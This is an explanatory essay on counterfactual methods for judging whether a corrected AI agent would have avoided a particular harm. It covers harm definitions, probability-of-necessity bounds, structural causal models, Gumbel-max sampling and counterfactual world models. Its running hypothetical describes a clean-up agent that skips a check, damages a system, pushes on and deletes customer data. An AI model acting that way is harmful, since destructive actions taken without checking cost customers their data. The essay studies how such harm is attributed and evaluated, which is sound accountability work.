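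*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the systems they reach. Of the 435 works it reviewed, only 27 offered any way to roll back. An evaluator can sometimes use test accounts or a private copy of a service instead. Recorded replies are a poorer substitute. In Li and colleagues' setup, a web request that doesn't match the recording counts as an error, and they exclude the task. With a corrected agent, this rule would remove the runs in which it did something new.

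People can't go back to an earlier state either. An employee who answered the clean-up agent's question last week now knows how the job ended and may answer differently. The evaluator could instead ask someone who hasn't seen the case, which is practical here because the corrected agent would ask only about 13 times in 133 runs. Simulating a person is easier, but the evaluator would again have to choose how that person behaves.

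Markets are harder still. An evaluator can restore a trading agent and show it last month's prices, but those prices already reflect other traders' reactions to the old agent's orders. They won't change in response to the corrected agent's orders, so its trades would appear to have no effect on the market.

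## Would this particular harm have been avoided?

Suppose the logged clean-up agent has destroyed a customer's data, and the customer asks whether the corrected agent would have destroyed it too. The answer depends on whether the two agents would cause harm in the same jobs or in different ones. The evaluator can't observe this, because each job happens only once, with one agent, and can't work it out from the two harm rates, 11.66% and 2.8%, even if both are known exactly.

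### Harm as a comparison within one case

The two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare both raise survival from 50% to 80%, but only one of them ever kills a patient who would have lived without it. To express the difference, they define the harm of an action a with outcome y by comparing it with a default action ā in the same case:

h(a, y) = Σ_{y*} P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

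Here U measures how well off the person is, and Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have had. The formula counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. The benefit b has the same form with the two utilities swapped, so it counts only the cases in which the person would have been worse off. Every case adds its gain to b or its loss to h, which gives the identity

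E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h].

| Treatment | Patients it saves | Patients it kills | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures 60%, no effect on the rest | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Cures 80%, kills the rest | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

A trial measures only the last column. With the corrected clean-up agent as the default, the logged agent's expected harm is the share of jobs that only it would spoil, and its expected benefit is the share that only the corrected agent would spoil. We can calculate the difference between these shares from the harm rates (8.86 percentage points), but not the shares themselves.

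Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, consider this comparison too simple. Suppose an agent deletes a database a minute before a failing disk would have destroyed it. The owner would have lost the data anyway, so the comparison finds no harm, although most people would say that the agent harmed the owner. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

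- The person ends up worse off than some default level of wellbeing.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

We can test for causation by holding other facts as they actually were. The disk did not destroy the data, because the agent had already deleted it. If we hold that fact fixed, the data would have survived without the deletion, so the agent caused the loss.

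The default level separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter only in a country where waiters can count on tips. Beckers and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver. They call this harm but not "strict" harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. The driver might reply that the car could have alerted him, which would make the dispute about which alternatives to consider.

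They also object to default actions. If the default is to follow the clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them can never harm a patient, even one who has a severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline, and that "no treatment" is the obvious one here. They also offer a counterexample to the causal definition. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so under the causal definition the officer harmed him.

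The simple comparison is the right one for the customer's question. If the disk was about to fail, a corrected agent would not have saved the data. Whether the logged agent caused the damage is a separate question, and a court may have to answer both.

### What the two rates allow

Imagine that each of 10,000 jobs happens twice, once with each agent, under the same chance events. Let n be the number of jobs that end in harm both times.

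| | Corrected agent: harm | Corrected agent: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged agent: harm | n | 1,166 − n | 1,166 |
| Logged agent: no harm | 280 − n | 8,554 + n | 8,834 |
| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

No entry can be negative, so n lies between 0 and 280. The correction therefore avoids between 886 and 1,166 of the logged agent's harms (76% to 100%). It also causes new harm in 280 − n jobs, or 0% to 2.8% of all runs.

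Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the share of harms avoided under the name *probability of necessity* (PN), the probability that a harm would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. Writing p_log and p_cor for the harm rates, their bounds are

max(0, p_log − p_cor) ÷ p_log ≤ PN ≤ min(p_log, 1 − p_cor) ÷ p_log.

These bounds are provably the tightest possible without further data or assumptions. The formula also requires the two agents' jobs to be equally dangerous, so it fails if a dispatcher sends one agent the riskier jobs.

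When the correction lowers the harm rate, the lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *relative risk*, p_log ÷ p_cor. For the clean-up agents, RR is about 4.2, which gives a lower bound of about 76%. PN equals this bound if the corrected agent never causes harm in a job that the logged agent would have completed safely, an assumption called *monotonicity*. This is plausible for a correction that only adds a check, but less so for a retrained model, which may have learned new harmful behavior.

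More data of the same kind can't replace the assumption. Suppose a random number u between 0 and 1 stands for all the chance events in a job, and the logged agent causes harm whenever u is below 0.1166. The corrected agent might cause harm whenever u is below 0.028, so that all its harmful jobs are also harmful with the logged agent. Or it might cause harm whenever u is above 0.972, so that none of them are. Its harm rate is 2.8% in both cases, and a million live runs of each agent would look the same too, because no job appears in the data with both agents. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of mechanisms, u and 1 − u, to prove that a model trained on such data cannot be used to answer single-run questions, however large the model or the dataset.

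### What the record of the run adds

The log records the agent's choices as well as whether each run ended in harm. In about 1,720 of the 10,000 runs, the agent happened to make both of the corrected agent's choices, and about 42 of those runs ended in harm. In those 42 runs, the corrected agent would have acted identically and caused the same harm. So n is at least 42, the correction avoids at most 96% of the harms, and it causes new harm in at most 2.4% of runs.

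In most harmful runs, though, the agent skipped the check, damaged the system and pushed on. An agent that always behaved like this would damage the system and then cause harm in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of jobs. The corrected agent causes harm in 2.8% of jobs. Even if all of those were among the 20%, only 2.8 / 20 = 14% of these harms would have happened anyway, so the correction would have avoided the harm in such a run with a probability of at least 86%.

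The probability that the customer's harm would have been avoided therefore depends on how much of the run the evaluator takes into account. It is at least 76% if the evaluator knows only that the run was harmful, and at least 86% if the evaluator also knows that the agent made both mistakes. If the agent made neither mistake, the probability is exactly zero.

Facts known before the job starts can also help, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half the jobs run on old servers, where the correction cuts the harm rate from 20% to 1%, and half on new ones, where it raises the rate from 3.32% to 4.6%. The overall rates are still 11.66% and 2.8%, but the evaluator now knows that the correction causes new harm in at least 0.64% of all jobs and avoids at least 81% of the harms that would have occurred without it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation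 with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds using incomplete knowledge of what influences what, and *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for more than two actions and outcomes.

### Infer, change, recompute

To get a single number instead of a range, the evaluator has to assume how chance events turn into outcomes. A *structural causal model* does this by writing each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a chance event, so once the chance events are known, every variable is determined.

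For the clean-up job, the evaluator can reuse the two random numbers shared by both agents. Damage occurs if the first, u, is below the damage rate for the agent's first action, and harm occurs if the second, v, is below the harm rate for the situation. In the run considered here, the agent skipped the check, damaged the system, pushed on and caused harm.

1. **Infer the chance events.** The damage after a skip shows that u was below 0.5, and the harm after pushing on shows that v was below 0.4. Within those ranges, every value is equally likely.
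2. **Change the policy.** The corrected agent checks its target, and asks if it finds damage.
3. **Recompute the outcome.** After a check, the system is damaged only if u is below 0.1, which now has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 20%. Harm then follows with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25%. In the other 80% of cases the system is sound, and harm follows with probability 0.02 ÷ 0.4 = 5%.

The total is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 9%, so the correction would have avoided this harm with 91% probability. The 9% is more than three times the corrected agent's ordinary harm rate because some of the bad luck in the recorded run carries over to the corrected run.

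Another model fits the log equally well. If harm after asking in a damaged system occurred when v was above 0.9, instead of below 0.1, its rate would still be 10%, but the answer for this run would be 4% instead of 9%. Averaging the answers over all logged runs doesn't show which model is right, because both models average 2.8%. Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that this average equals the new policy's expected result for any structural model with the right probabilities.

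### The Gumbel-max model

A threshold on one random number is a natural choice for a yes-or-no event. Oberst and Sontag use an example with four possible results to show that it is less natural when there are many. Suppose a tool returns messages 1 to 4 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% after one command, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% after another. The agent ran the first command and got message 2. If the messages are laid out along the line from 0 to 1 in numerical order, the second command would have produced message 3. If messages 3 and 4 swap places, it would have produced message 4. Message 3 is an odd answer, because the second command makes it less likely and leaves message 2 as likely as before.

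The *Gumbel-max* model avoids choosing an order. Each possible result i gets a score

log p_i + g_i,

where p_i is its probability and g_i is a separate random draw from the Gumbel distribution. The result with the highest score occurs. This reproduces the probabilities exactly. For the counterfactual, the evaluator infers which draws could have produced the recorded result, keeps them, and replaces the old probabilities with the new ones.

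The Gumbel-max model has a property Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. If result i occurred, result j can replace it only if j's probability has grown by a larger factor than i's. This condition rules out message 3. With only two possible results, stability implies monotonicity, and the model gives the same 9% as the thresholds on u and v.

Stability is a reasonable preference, but it is an assumption. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish Gumbel-max from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. They knew of no other stable mechanism that works for every set of probabilities, but had not proved that none exists.

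They used the model to look for faults in a treatment policy for simulated sepsis patients. They trained the policy on 1,000 recorded runs that omitted blood sugar and diabetes. Estimates from self-normalised importance sampling and a learned simulator both placed it above the policy that had produced the records, although it was much worse. The counterfactual runs overestimated the new policy just as much, but they could be compared with individual patients. In 10% of the runs, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. For one such patient, the new policy would have stopped treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low. The predictions for single runs were wrong, but a doctor could have seen why by reading the patient's chart.

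### Replaying a language model's choices

A language model draws each token at random, and here the developer can choose the mechanism for the draw instead of guessing it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) describes a sampler that uses Gumbel-max and stores the state of the random-number generator at every token. Anyone can later change part of the text and regenerate the rest with the same draws. If the deployed agent used this sampler, the regenerated text is what its software would have written, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Reusing the original seed isn't enough if the changed text has a different length. Stability can also fail if the sampler considers only the most probable tokens, which is a common setting.

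When nobody saved the sampler's random draws, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers possible draws from the finished text. This again requires an assumption about how the sampler worked, and the real sampler may have worked differently.

Matching draws token by token can also miss what an action means. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that hides from a bear by choosing option 2. In another scene, option 2 means facing a lion. A token-level counterfactual makes option 2 more likely there because the agent chose "2" before, even though that choice was cautious. Using only samples from the model, the paper's method sorts actions by meaning, such as cautious or brave, infers the chance events behind the meaning, and then finds an action that fits.

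In their tests on a game and two writing tasks, this method kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than the token-level method did. However, they designed it for consistency, and the tests had no true counterfactual to compare with. The choice of categories also matters, because a category called "runs a command" would group a clean-up agent's harmless file listings with its deletions.

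Stored draws cover only the agent's side of the run. In a test environment, the evaluator may also be able to restore the environment's random-number stream, but a customer's server doesn't record network faults and disk errors in a form that anyone can replay.

### Testing single-run answers in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can repeat an event under the same hidden disturbance with a different action, so they know the true answer. *Counterfactual World Models* takes advantage of this. One of its examples is a boat pushed by a current that the model can't observe. An ordinary world model asked about a different heading predicts the average over all possible currents, and ignores what the boat's actual drift revealed. The paper's method adds the drift back:

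predicted outcome = observed outcome + (model's prediction for the new action − model's prediction for the old action).

This requires no new training. On four simulators, the predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46% without the method. On a fifth, which simulated an underwater vehicle, they explained 90–94%, but the method needed sixteen times as much data. In 35–69% of events, the method also found an action that would have reached a given goal, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the observed outcome.

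The method works because the current and the engine push the boat separately, so over a short time the current adds about the same drift whatever the boat's heading. It fails for sudden contacts and for disturbances that scale the action, such as a worn motor that delivers only part of each command.

The formula is mostly unsuitable for software agents, because a deletion is a sudden jump. Suppose that in damaged systems, harm follows asking 10% of the time and pushing on 40% of the time. If the logged agent pushed on and caused harm, the observed outcome is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 that asking would also have led to harm. But at most a quarter of the harms from pushing on could also have followed asking (0.1 / 0.4), so the true probability is between 0% and 25%.

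Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a world model on pairs of simulated events that share the same randomness but may have different actions. They prove that such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one when the environment is harder to predict than the effect of an action, and they report better policies in such settings. When no pairs are available, they infer the noise behind an observed event from an ordinary diffusion model and reuse it for the new action. They acknowledge that several structural models may fit the same environment, but any of them will do for training because the estimates are right on average. The choice matters more to a customer asking about one run, because the models may give different answers for that run.

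### Who needs the answer?

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argue that a decision requires only the probability of each outcome under each option. This is hard to dispute when choosing an agent. A company should prefer 280 harmful jobs to 1,166, whether or not the 280 are among the 1,166. A patient choosing between the two treatments has a 20% chance of dying with either, and doesn't know whether the second would kill her.

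Richens and colleagues reply that people also care about why a bad outcome occurred, and that doctors favour the treatment that never kills. They propose subtracting a penalty for counterfactual harm from the expected result. Using a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they find that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on an assumption about how each patient would have fared without the drug, which can't be checked with trial data.

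They also prove that any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. But "harmful" here already means counterfactual harm, so the proof won't persuade someone who doubts that this quantity should guide decisions. When the mechanism is unknown, they suggest using the highest harm consistent with the rates. That is 20% for both treatments, so the cautious version of the rule doesn't distinguish between them either.

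Knowledge of the mechanism is valuable in this example, but doctors can also use it when they decide by survival rates. In the model, the second treatment kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it. If doctors could test for the allergy, they would give the second treatment to everyone else, all of whom would survive, and the first to the allergic patients, 80% of whom would survive. Overall survival would rise to 96%, and to make these choices the doctors would need only each treatment's survival rate in each group.

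The objection has less force after the harm has happened. As Oberst and Sontag note, a malpractice claim must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach of proper care, which is a claim about one case. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a probability of necessity above 50% if there is no confounding. The clean-up agent's relative risk is 4.2, well above that threshold.

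The rule is conservative, because a lower relative risk doesn't show that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a weaker correction had reduced the harm rate only to 7%. The relative risk would be 1.67, and the correction would have avoided somewhere between 40% and 100% of the harms. A court could not tell from the rates whether a given harm was more likely than not avoidable.

The correction may also lead to claims from new people. A customer who loses data to the corrected agent could argue that they would have kept it under the old one. Across the corrected agent's harmful runs, the log is compatible with any probability from 0% to 85% that the old agent would have avoided the harm.
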